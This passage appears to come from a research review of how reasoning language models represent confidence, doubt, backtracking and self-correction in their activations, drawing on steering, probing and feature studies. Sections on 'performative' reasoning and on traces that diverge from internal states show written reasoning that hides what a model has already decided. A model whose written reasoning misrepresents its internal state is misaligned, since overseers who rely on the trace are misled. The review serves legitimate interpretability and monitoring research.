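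The removal also does not separate reflection from uncertainty. Hu and colleagues chose layers using word patterns for checking, doubt, backtracking, self-correction and changes of strategy, all counted together, so their final direction could represent any of these or a mixture.

### Two routes to self-correction

Looking for a single trigger may be a mistake, because revision may have several triggers. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, propose two routes. On the procedural route, the model works step by step and responds when an error becomes visible, such as a contradiction or a failed check. On the epistemic route, no error is visible, but the model writes that it is unsure and goes back to check. In the invented trace, sentence 2 ("I'm not completely sure about that") would start the epistemic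 route. If the model had instead got 41 and then listed 33 numbers, the mismatch would start the procedural route.

One study used GPT-5 as a judge to find responses to 600 maths problems in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Each of four reasoning models did so in 622 to 755 of 4,800 responses, and 22 to 35 per cent of these corrections were not prompted by a visible error. Six ordinary models did so in only 10 to 44 responses each. Their share of corrections without a visible error ranged from zero to 20.5 per cent, so for some it was not much lower than for the reasoning models. The two groups differed mainly in how often they corrected themselves.

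When doubt arose without a visible error, on average only 24.4 per cent of the corrections it prompted came when the reasoning was wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that this doubt is still worth having, because some errors never become visible and an unreliable warning of them is more useful than no warning.

Their experiments support the view that written doubt helps models correct their errors. They cut off failed solutions from two base models at various points and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models then reached the right answer in around 15 per cent of cases. Without the added sentence, they almost never recovered when the cut came 90 per cent of the way through. The sentence doesn't say where the error is, so the base models must have had some ability to find and fix errors that they weren't using. Unfortunately, the experiment had no control with a neutral sentence,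 which matters because "Then" worked so well for Chang and colleagues. In the opposite experiment, models were trained on 800 of their own correct solutions that expressed no doubt. The score of an R1-derived model with 32 billion parameters fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent on competition problems.

Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to bring a model's uncertainty below a given level. Let H be the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. Suppose that whenever H is above the level, the model writes a word of doubt with probability at least ρ, that each such word lowers H by at least δ, and that other words never raise it. H then falls by at least ρδ per token on average, so the expected time to get below the level is at most H₀/(ρδ), where H₀ is the starting value. (The paper's bound is slightly lower because it doesn't account for the fact that H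 can end up below the level.) With H₀ = 2, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 tokens. The proof assumes that every expression of doubt is informative, but R1's rumination about the robe is a counterexample.

### What activations say about the two routes

Kim and colleagues support their proposal with evidence from text, not activations, but they also claim that a model's internal doubt can't affect what follows until the model writes it down. They reason that this is because the model generates each token from the previous tokens.

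In ordinary transformers, the attention step at each token reads the activations of earlier tokens, not just their words, so the model can use information that it hasn't written down. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about a model's answer and found that restoring the activation at the line break after the answer was enough to recover much of the model's ability to detect errors, even though the line break itself expresses no doubt. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason in activations without writing anything. In 32 per cent of cases, these models settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another.

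It is more plausible that doubt can have an effect without being written down, but that writing it down may make it much more effective. When the model processes later tokens, it can use an activation from layer 20 only in the layers above, which leaves few layers to act on it. Once the model has written "I'm not sure", the doubt is available to later tokens from the first layer onwards.

If there are two routes, the activations before a correction should depend on which one the model takes. A model that has just written a contradiction can detect it from the text alone. A model that rechecks a step without a visible cause needs some internal signal, and that signal should be closer to the uncertainty directions. No one has compared the two cases. In the R1-derived models, around two thirds of the successful corrections followed a visible error, so an average like Ward and colleagues' probably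 reflects mostly those corrections. That might be one reason their direction was so hard to identify with uncertainty. Extracting a separate direction for each kind of correction would be a straightforward next step.

### Carrying out the revision

Making a model reconsider its answer doesn't ensure a better one. When Yan and colleagues steered the R1-derived Llama model towards reflection on school-level maths, it used 124 per cent more tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.16 points. The model already solved 90 per cent of these problems, so it had little room to improve, but on the harder set it used 50 per cent more tokens and gained only 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues found larger gains, but in models that seldom reflect without steering.

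Activations contain a little information about whether a revision will succeed. In Gemma, the activation at the line break after a wrong answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.89 whether the model would flag the error. Among the wrong answers that the model changed, the same activation predicted with an AUROC of only 0.61 whether the new answer would be right, although the model's reported confidence and token probabilities didn't predict this at all. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model represents which errors it can fix. They suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but they used factual questions and didn't test any reasoning models.

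None of the directions for reflection or backtracking isolates this last part. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found the nearest candidates, which are features in Llama-3.3-70B that peak just after a correction begins. Other features it found are active well before the correction. But the model begins a correction by saying that something was wrong, so even the features that peak just after the start may be involved in announcing the correction.

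The model may have no direction for carrying out a revision. In the invented trace, it fixes its answer by subtracting 8 from 41, the same arithmetic it would have done if it had used the right method from the start. Venhoff and colleagues' scheme labels that sentence as deduction. If the activations during such a sentence look like those during any other deduction, then only detecting the error and triggering a revision are specific to self-correction.

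## How confidence and backtracking affect each other

A natural explanation for backtracking is that a reasoning model keeps going after proposing an answer because it isn't confident enough to stop. Yan and colleagues found an association between token entropy and reflection, but this doesn't establish that low confidence causes backtracking. In the most direct test so far, Cheng and colleagues steered confidence and measured backtracking, and also steered backtracking and measured confidence.

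### Steering each and measuring both

The experiments used three models with 32 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a model derived from R1, here called R1-Distill. They worked on three sets of maths problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. From these answer proposals, the researchers computed two difference-in-means directions:

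- **Confidence:** They asked the model after each proposal how confident it was, from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for 100 low-confidence proposals from the average for 100 high-confidence ones. The activations came from the last token of the added question.
- **Commitment:** They subtracted the average activation for earlier proposals from the average for final ones. These activations came from the last token of the proposal.

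They added or subtracted each direction at a single token, usually scaled to the length of the average activation at that layer. They then measured the probability that a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" would come directly after a proposal, and the confidence the model reported. The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction, on 500 new proposals per model. The next-word direction, a control, contrasts proposals after which a backtracking word was likely with those after which it was unlikely.

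| Model | Direction | Gap in backtracking probability | Gap in reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Olmo 3 | Next word | 0.786 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 3 | Next word | 0.954 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| R1-Distill | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |
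| R1-Distill | Next word | 0.945 | 1.08 |

Steering confidence changed backtracking about as much as steering commitment did. In Olmo, subtracting the confidence direction raised the backtracking probability by 36 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22. Steering commitment had a weak effect on reported confidence, only 9 to 29 per cent as large as the effect of steering confidence. The real difference is probably larger, because reported confidence was already close to 9 for many proposals and couldn't go much higher.

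Each figure comes from the benchmark and layer that gave the best vector for that outcome, so the two figures in a row can belong to different vectors. This doesn't explain the asymmetry. The Olmo vector that best steered backtracking came from competition maths problems. Among the vectors from the same problems, the best one for reported confidence was one layer earlier and still had a gap of about 3.5.

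The confidence direction also does not simply represent position in the trace, although models tend to report more confidence later on. When Cheng and colleagues matched the high- and low-confidence proposals by position, they removed 83 per cent of the difference in position, but the direction kept 89 per cent of its effect on backtracking. The direction does not simply represent the probability of a backtracking word either. If it did, the next-word direction should also have changed reported confidence, but it barely did.

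The controls don't include random vectors of the same length. A random vector would also tend to have opposite effects when added and subtracted, so it isn't clear how large a gap between the two effects to expect by chance. The consistent direction of the effects is more convincing, since adding a confidence vector reduced backtracking and subtracting it increased backtracking in all three models and with the vectors from all five benchmarks.

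### Assessments and connecting words

The logit lens suggests that the two directions represent different kinds of thing. In Olmo, the high end of the confidence direction favours words such as "flawless" and "perfected", and the low end favours "questionable", "controversial" and "unclear". In R1-Distill, the low end favours Chinese words for "uncertain" and "not necessarily". The commitment direction mostly concerns how the next sentence starts. In Olmo, subtracting it favours "However", "But" and "Therefore", while adding it favours the first characters of the marker that ends the reasoning. (In the other two models, the words at that end are hard to interpret.)

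This suggests a simple explanation for the asymmetry. There is no reason a vector that makes "But" less likely should affect whether the model writes 6 or 8 when asked how confident it is. Cheng and colleagues also steered at the end of the confidence question, after the model had processed its proposal. A fairer test would steer commitment at the proposal and ask for the confidence afterwards. If the reported confidence still didn't change, that would be better evidence that commitment doesn't affect it.

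Although the gaps in backtracking are similar, the commitment direction's effect depends more on whether the proposal is final. Subtracting this direction in Olmo raised the backtracking probability by 48 points after final proposals but only 6 after earlier ones. Subtracting the confidence direction raised it by 43 points after final proposals and 30 after earlier ones. The other models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Perhaps subtracting the commitment direction has little effect after earlier proposals because it makes "Therefore" more likely as well as "But", and "Therefore" doesn't count as a backtracking word.

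The confidence and commitment directions can also work best at different layers. In Olmo, steering backtracking worked best at layer 23 with the confidence direction and layer 43 with the commitment direction. That would make sense if the model first assessed its answer and later chose its next word. But the best layers were closer in Qwen (47 and 51) and the same in R1-Distill (46). In all three models, the change still passes through several later layers, unlike with the last-layer confidence vector that Zhang and colleagues used.

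### How perpendicular directions can have the same effect

The confidence and commitment directions have almost the same effect on backtracking, even though they are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0.028 and is never above 0.122 in the ten layers around the one where the confidence direction steers backtracking best. They can have similar effects because, as in attribution patching, the effect of adding a small vector is roughly its dot product with the output's gradient, and perpendicular vectors can have the same dot product with the gradient.

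The following numbers are invented as an illustration. Suppose the activation has two entries, the confidence direction is (1, 0) and the commitment direction is (0, 1). The gradient of backtracking is (−0.7, −0.7), so both entries reduce it equally. The gradient of reported confidence is (0.9, 0.1), so it depends mainly on the first entry. The table includes two more vectors of length 1:

| Vector added | Change in backtracking | Change in reported confidence |
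|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1, 0) | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Commitment (0, 1) | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Equal mixture (0.71, 0.71) | −0.99 | +0.71 |
| Difference (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | +0.57 |

The first two rows reproduce the asymmetry. Backtracking and reported confidence both depend on the first entry, so neither has to cause the other. Both could result from the same earlier assessment, so the experiments don't establish that the model uses its confidence to determine whether to backtrack.

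The third row shows that a mixture of the two directions would affect backtracking more than either alone. A mixture should also change reported confidence considerably. The next-word direction's effect on backtracking was larger by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, but it didn't change reported confidence considerably. Backtracking in these models therefore probably depends on something beyond the two directions, and two entries are too few to describe it.

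The fourth vector would raise reported confidence without affecting backtracking. Cheng and colleagues didn't look for one like it. If it exists, only part of what determines reported confidence affects backtracking.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and a vector whose length equals the activation's isn't a small change. The example shows how the results are possible, but it can't be used to predict their size.

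The cosine doesn't predict effects well either. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, examined how Gemma 2 2B handles questions about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia. A difference-in-means direction separated these perfectly from questions about real places, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers also compared detection and control directions for output formatting, which is easy to steer. When they built the two directions separately, the cosine between them was again close to chance, so it didn't show which behaviour they could steer.

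### From the next word to the end of the trace

A model that doesn't write "Wait" may still keep reasoning. To see whether it stops, Cheng and colleagues took earlier proposals that a backtracking word had followed, and tried several interventions. They steered confidence at the proposal's last token, or they edited the text by adding a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 41". As a control, they added the neutral sentence "So the answer is 41". They then measured how often the reasoning ended within 128 tokens. The changes, in percentage points, were:

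| Intervention and outcome | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: backtracking word next | −47.9 | −70.3 | −70.8 |
| Steering: reasoning ends | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |
| Confident sentence: backtracking word next | −2.7 | −13.9 | −31.0 |
| Confident sentence: reasoning ends | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Neutral sentence: backtracking word next | +6.3 | −3.4 | −10.8 |
| Neutral sentence: reasoning ends | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |

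Steering was much better than the confident sentence at preventing a backtracking word, but worse at ending the reasoning. In Olmo, steering reduced the probability of a backtracking word from 86 to 38 per cent but raised the share of traces that ended soon only from 3.5 to 14 per cent. The researchers steered at just one token, so the model could easily start checking again a sentence later. The gap in backtracking probability is therefore a poor measure of commitment.

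Much of the added sentence's effect didn't depend on its confident tone. The neutral sentence had 39 per cent of the confident sentence's effect in Olmo and more than half in the other two models. Models often repeat an answer just before they stop, so repeating it may itself make stopping more likely.

Steering worked better than editing the text for making a model continue. After final proposals in Qwen, subtracting the confidence direction lowered the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 27.8 percentage points. Replacing the proposal with a doubtful version lowered it by 15.8 points, and adding a doubtful sentence lowered it by 4.6 points.

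The researchers steered at every token after a proposal to influence the rest of the trace, using strengths that kept accuracy roughly constant. Adding confidence after earlier proposals shortened the remaining trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Subtracting confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens and added nearly five proposals. In one example, R1-Distill correctly calculated that someone spent 155 dollars on lunch. Without steering, it wrote that it was confident and stopped. With confidence subtracted, it gave the same answer, reread the problem and wrote "Wait, hold on".

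Added confidence seems to make a model keep its answer whether or not the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues tested this on problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong answers. After proposing a wrong answer, Olmo went on to the right one 16 per cent of the time without steering and 11 per cent with added confidence. After proposing a right answer, it ended with a wrong one 7 per cent of the time without steering and 4 per cent with added confidence. R1-Distill showed the same pattern, but Qwen hardly changed. This fits Kumaran's finding that reported confidence predicts whether a model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

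Steering at a tenth of full strength from the first token shortened traces by 8.4 per cent in Qwen, 15.2 per cent in Olmo and 20.0 per cent in R1-Distill. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5). But Olmo's average over all five benchmarks also fell, by 2.3 points, and the 95 per cent interval for that drop excludes zero.

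The researchers suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have been useful. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo recovered most of the loss, reaching 79.2 per cent on AIME, but the traces were only 7.1 per cent shorter. The delay didn't help R1-Distill, which scored 63.3 per cent on AIME without steering, 60.8 with immediate steering and 58.3 with delayed steering, although these differences are also within the range of chance.

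### Does the model normally use the confidence direction?

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering a model by adding a vector may not have the same effect as the model's own changes along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Copying only part of a change in confidence can affect backtracking even when the whole change doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example, applied here to confidence. Suppose that becoming more confident changes the activation by (1, 0), but only the second entry affects backtracking, with a gradient of (0, −1). The natural change then has no effect on backtracking. If a researcher copies only the part of the change that lies along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the projection is 0.71,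 so this adds (0.5, 0.5) and lowers backtracking by 0.5. This happens because the diagonal includes both entries, so projecting a change in the first entry onto it also changes the second.

Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are especially prone to this illusion. Cheng and colleagues' direction is less prone to it because it is the whole average difference between high and low confidence. But they measured that difference after asking the model about its confidence, then added it in contexts where the model had not been asked. They also scaled it to the length of an average activation, which is probably much longer than the natural difference. By comparison, Kumaran and colleagues steered abstention with vectors only 1.5 to 6 per cent as long as the activation. Cheng and colleagues' direction still shortened the traces at a tenth of full strength, which somewhat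 eases the concern about its length.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely match no activation that any prompt could produce. This is a weak objection to steering, because there are only countably many prompts. The activations they produce are points that take up no volume, so practically any change, however small, would miss them all. It matters more whether steered activations are close enough to natural ones for the later layers to process them similarly.

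Unsteered traces provide more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues projected the activation at each proposal onto the confidence direction and compared the result with whether the model stopped there. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, where the maximum possible was 0.87. Reported confidence had weaker correlations with stopping, at 0.33 and 0.26. In traces with wrong answers, it had practically no correlation with stopping (0.09 and −0.03), while the projections still had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. The activations therefore contain information about stopping that the model's reports leave out. Some of that information could be about position, since the model always stops at the last proposal. The researchers don't report projections onto the direction they had matched by position. The low cosine between the two directions is compatible with these correlations, since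 projections onto perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

In R1-Distill, the correlation between the projection and stopping was 0.00, yet steering confidence changed backtracking more than in the other two models. This is the paper's strongest evidence that steering along a direction can have a large effect even when the projection onto it doesn't correlate with when the model normally stops.

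The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in R1-Distill (−0.46), which is puzzling because these words are rare after final proposals. The projection may have been highest at earlier proposals after which the model continued without a backtracking word, for example by repeating its answer. It would then predict the next word but not whether the model stops. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, which Olmo and Qwen went through, may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to tell.

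Confidence could still affect when R1-Distill stops, despite the zero correlation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three other models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering it. A direction chosen for detecting confidence might track stopping in R1-Distill too.

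Two other papers studied confidence and backtracking without steering, and their results seem to conflict. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to estimate how confident R1 was in its final answer. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in traces where this estimate wasn't high throughout as in traces where it was. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after the model had settled on its answer as before.

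The first result comes from comparing different traces, and the second from comparing parts of the same trace. Hard questions could cause both low confidence and frequent backtracking, so low-confidence traces could contain more backtracking even if confidence had little influence from one step to the next. In Cheng and colleagues' data, reported confidence had a rank correlation of 0.22 with stopping among proposals in the same trace, which suggests that the influence within a trace is weak but real.

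Confidence can't be the only influence anyway, because some traces end in resignation, with the model still unsure.

### In what sense are they distinct?

Commitment can clearly be decoded from activations. Projections onto the commitment direction had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.82 with stopping, close to the maximum of 0.87. Reported confidence is a different quantity, and its correlation with stopping was only 0.15 across all proposals. A monitor could therefore track the two separately, although Cheng and colleagues don't report how accurately projections onto the confidence direction predict reported confidence.

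There is fairly good evidence that the confidence and commitment directions are geometrically distinct. Confidence directions from different benchmarks had cosines of at least 0.85 with one another, so noisy estimates can't explain why their cosine with the commitment direction is close to zero. The choice of tokens might explain it, as it partly did with Braun's vectors. The layer also matters, because the researchers measured Olmo's cosine around layer 23, far from layer 43, where its commitment direction works best. Extracting both directions at the end of the proposal and comparing them at every layer would show whether they are distinct.

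The moderate cosine similarity that Venhoff and colleagues found between their uncertainty and backtracking vectors doesn't contradict this, because they derived both vectors from the wording of the reasoning trace and used the same comparison set for both.

Steering confidence changes backtracking, so the two are not functionally distinct. The dependence seems mostly one-sided, since steering commitment changes backtracking but has little effect on reported confidence. But if the commitment direction is only a preference for certain words, the experiment hasn't tested whether deciding to stop makes the model more confident.

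## Following the representations while a model revises its reasoning

Steering a model's confidence changes how often it backtracks, but this doesn't establish whether doubt comes before revision when no one steers the model. If doubt normally leads to revision, it should be detectable in the activations before the revision starts, and ideally before the model writes anything doubtful. To check this, a researcher needs to measure doubt in the activations at every token or sentence of the reasoning trace, producing a time series to compare with the text.

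### Four kinds of reading

The simplest method is to project each activation onto a fixed direction, such as one for doubt. This measures doubt only where the direction still represents it, and a direction extracted at the end of a question about confidence may represent something else at a comma in the middle of a calculation. The projection also varies with the current word. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) argue that linear probes often learn such surface wording. They therefore train a classifier on the change that each layer makes to the activation, which removes much of what stays constant across layers, including the word's identity. However, they applied it to ready-made answers, not to traces that a model was still writing.

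A second kind of reading comes from a probe that predicts the model's eventual answer from the activations so far. The probe's confidence measures how predictable that answer is, and the answer may differ from the one the model currently favours. Suppose a model has just made a mistake that points to answer C, but its activations already contain signs that it will notice the mistake and choose B. A good probe would predict B with high confidence, even though the model is about to revise its answer.

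Researchers can also force an early answer by cutting off the trace, adding the marker that ends the reasoning and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. This measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. But the interruption is artificial, and the model may give the result of a half-finished calculation as its answer. In two R1-derived models, forced answers became less accurate predictors of the final answer in the second half of the trace.

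Token entropy can be measured without using a probe or interrupting the model's reasoning, but it measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have little to do with the answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) examined two traces closely and found the largest relative peaks in its uncertainty measures at the opening of the trace and at the heading "Final Answer", so the highest peaks in these traces mostly marked formatting rather than doubt.

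### Answers that are settled early

*Reasoning Theater* applies two of these readings, the answer probe and the forced early answer, to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. For comparison, it also has another language model predict the answer from only the text of the trace so far. The questions are multiple-choice and come from either general exams or harder, graduate-level science.

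On the exam questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice accurately from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor matched their accuracy only later. The researchers call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They measured the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy changed over the trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions, about what it would be if the monitor rose from 40 to 95 per cent and the probe from 85 to 98 per cent. It was 0.012 on the science questions, where the text and the activations became informative at about the same rate.

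Some of the gap probably arises because the monitor was told to abstain unless the text clearly leaned towards an option, whereas the probe always had to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because there was almost no gap for R1 on the science questions under the same instructions. Much of the later text also seems to have been unnecessary, since stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent cut token use on the exam questions by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy.

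A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final answer with 32 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token and pools their activations, reached 88 per cent. The model evidently doesn't represent its eventual answer in a fixed direction at every token. A projection that returns to normal may therefore mean only that the current token doesn't carry the information. However, the pooled average still includes activations from before the model changed its answer, so an attention probe may detect the change late.

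As a control, the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that the real probe reads out an answer the model has already computed, rather than computing it itself. The control is too weak to support this conclusion, because random labels contain no general pattern for a probe to learn. A probe trained on real labels might learn to combine separate signs of which options are true before the model has combined them.

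### Do reconsiderations follow shifts in the probe?

In one of R1's traces, the probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the model corrected itself. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that is correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90 per cent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ, and then it corrected itself. In another trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 per cent from the start and stayed there while R1 went through all four options three times.

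These two cases don't represent a general rule. R1 backtracked or had sudden realisations only about twice as often per step in traces where the probe's confidence wasn't high throughout as in traces where it was. The two groups probably also differ in length, because longer traces have more chances for that confidence to drop. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes a stronger claim, that these behaviours occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

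The researchers also tested whether a reconsideration followed within ten steps of a shift, which they defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on the exam questions, but not on the science questions. On both sets, a reconsideration made little difference to whether a shift followed. In GPT-OSS, the order varied with the questions, the size of the shift and the length of the window. The paper concludes that there is no simple local relationship between the two.

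This is weaker evidence against a link than it may appear, because the definition of a shift includes rises in confidence as well as falls, and only a fall plausibly signals doubt. The ten-step window is also long, since each step is a paragraph. But the positive result for R1 is uncertain too, because the comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

### Silent error correction

A model might also correct an error without writing that it has done so. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such cases in nine models and seven sets of problems. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the activation, and treated the model as committed to that answer if the probability was above 0.3. They compared this with whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. On average, the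 two measures matched in 61.9 per cent of steps.

They then sorted the mismatches with five detectors. The most common type, at 58.0 per cent of all detections, was what they call confabulated steps, where the text and the reading differ but the reading hardly changes. Silent error correction, which they define as a run of mismatches followed by agreement with no explicit revision in the text, made up 5.2 per cent.

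This definition also fits cases without an error. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.8 at step 2, and the model states the answer at step 5. Steps 2 to 4 are mismatches, step 5 is a match, and the text contains no revision. The model reached the answer before writing it. A real silent correction would often look the same. While the model favoured a wrong answer, the correct one would have a low probability and wouldn't have appeared in the text, so the detector would count these steps as agreement. The mismatch would begin only once the model had switched to the correct answer.

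The paper's own checks point to this problem. The silent-correction detector was triggered in 2,320 of 12,004 responses, but never without at least one of the other four. In a separate audit, which reconstructed the readings from the text, it coincided most often with the detector for reaching the answer at least two steps early. The 5.2 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models silently correct errors. Finding real cases requires following the wrong answers as well as the right one, to see whether a wrong answer was ahead and then lost its lead.

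### Revision without any text

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* follows all the answers in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that makes this unusually easy. Huginn passes its activation through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces any output. Its training varied the number of repetitions, so its final layers can turn the activation into probabilities after any of them. These are exactly the probabilities the model would have given had it stopped there, so the method doesn't need an approximation such as the logit lens.

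The researchers gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and let it run for 30 repetitions. When asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The paper counts lasting switches like this as backtracking, which occurred in 32 per cent of cases.

In 72 per cent of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper gives the chance level as 25 per cent, but the abandoned answers it counts are all among the three wrong options, so chance would be 33 per cent, and the preference is still strong. The new answer was correct in 52 per cent of the switches. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher with backtracking than without. This must be a relative difference, because a difference of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without backtracking at 18 per cent,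 which is worse than guessing. The paper attributes the advantage to the revisions, but the questions on which the model switches may differ from the others in other ways.

Ordinary reasoning models may not revise their answers in this way, since their layers don't repeat and their training never required a usable answer halfway through. The readings also track only the answers, so they show that "fish" stopped being the leading answer but not whether a representation of doubt became active beforehand.

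### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

Researchers can also summarise the whole course of uncertainty without locating any revision. Grünefeld and colleagues computed three measures at every token:

- the entropy of the next-token probabilities
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. It is largest at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain
- the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's parameters, which estimates how much p would change if training had produced slightly different parameters

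They computed each measure both for the next token and for the model's eventual answer, which gave six time series. They summarised each series by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, by its slope, and by how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier used these summaries to predict whether the final answer was right.

The AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 on school-level maths problems for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On logic problems it ranged from 0.52, hardly better than guessing, to 0.80. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. The decline was straighter in wrong traces for the reasoning models but in right traces for Llama 3.1, so the same measure can indicate an error in one model and a correct answer in another.

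The first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801, almost as high as the best result for full traces. This is useful for stopping a bad attempt early. It also suggests that the classifier, like Yuan and colleagues' error probe, mostly detects how hard the problem is. On school-level problems, 300 tokens may also be most of an ordinary model's solution. For Qwen 3, an existing score that averages confidence over the trace did as well as the full set of summaries (0.728 versus 0.727).

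In an example closer to a revision, Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely a die was to give a certain kind of result once than twice in a row. It correctly calculated the probabilities as 50 and 25 per cent, and considered both their difference and their ratio. When it chose the ratio, which gave the wrong answer, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. In a correct trace for a similar problem, the signal peaked when the model chose the difference. Uncertainty may therefore mark the points where a model chooses between approaches, whether or not it chooses well. But this evidence comes from a single pair of traces, and many other peaks had no obvious cause.

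### What becomes active around a correction

The most detailed time course comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, by adding an unrelated feature to its activations at every token. In one example, they asked it how to calculate probability while adding a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started a better explanation. It restarted in 7.4 per cent of the steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses from various models.

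The researchers aligned 146 successful corrections at the first word of the correction and tracked two groups of sparse autoencoder features. They had found the first group, 26 features, by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. These features were active while the model was off topic, but their activity began to fall as the correction approached and fell further afterwards. The second group had descriptions containing words such as "self-correct" or "mistake". These features showed little activity at first, became more active as the correction approached and peaked shortly after it began.

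This looks like noticing followed by deciding to revise, two of the three parts of self-correction, but that interpretation is uncertain. The first group was 4.4 times as active before the correction as in 50 responses that were on topic from the start, and still 2.1 times as active afterwards. This shows that the features respond to being off topic. To show that they help start a correction, one would need to compare their activity here with their activity in responses that went equally far off topic and never recovered. Also, about half of the 26 features were no more active, and in some cases less active, on mismatched answers than on matching ones.

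Setting all 26 features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of responses, while doing the same to equally active random features gave a rate of 7.9 per cent. This is some evidence that the 26 features help cause restarts, but most restarts don't depend on them.

The model also doesn't need to detect the steering itself, because reading the off-topic text can be enough to prompt a correction. When the researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer into a run without steering, the model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering on the same prompts.

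The disturbance was also artificial, because the researchers kept pushing the model towards an irrelevant subject. A sudden paragraph about body positions is much easier to notice than a mistake like counting 12 twice. The study is a good template for aligning activations to corrections, but its time course may not apply to a reasoning model that rechecks its own arithmetic.

### The path through activation space

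Gjølbye and colleagues followed the whole activation, not just its projection onto one direction. They treated the activations at every tenth token as points on a path and measured its directness:

directness = distance from the first point to the last / total length of the path

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (6, 0) has two segments of length 5 and ends 6 units from its start, so its directness is 6/10 = 0.6.

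Longer traces have less direct paths for purely mathematical reasons. If every step has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, n steps end at a distance of √n from the start. Dividing this by the path length, n, gives a directness of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400, even though the model does the same kind of thing in both. Harder problems lead to longer traces, so their paths seem to wander more.

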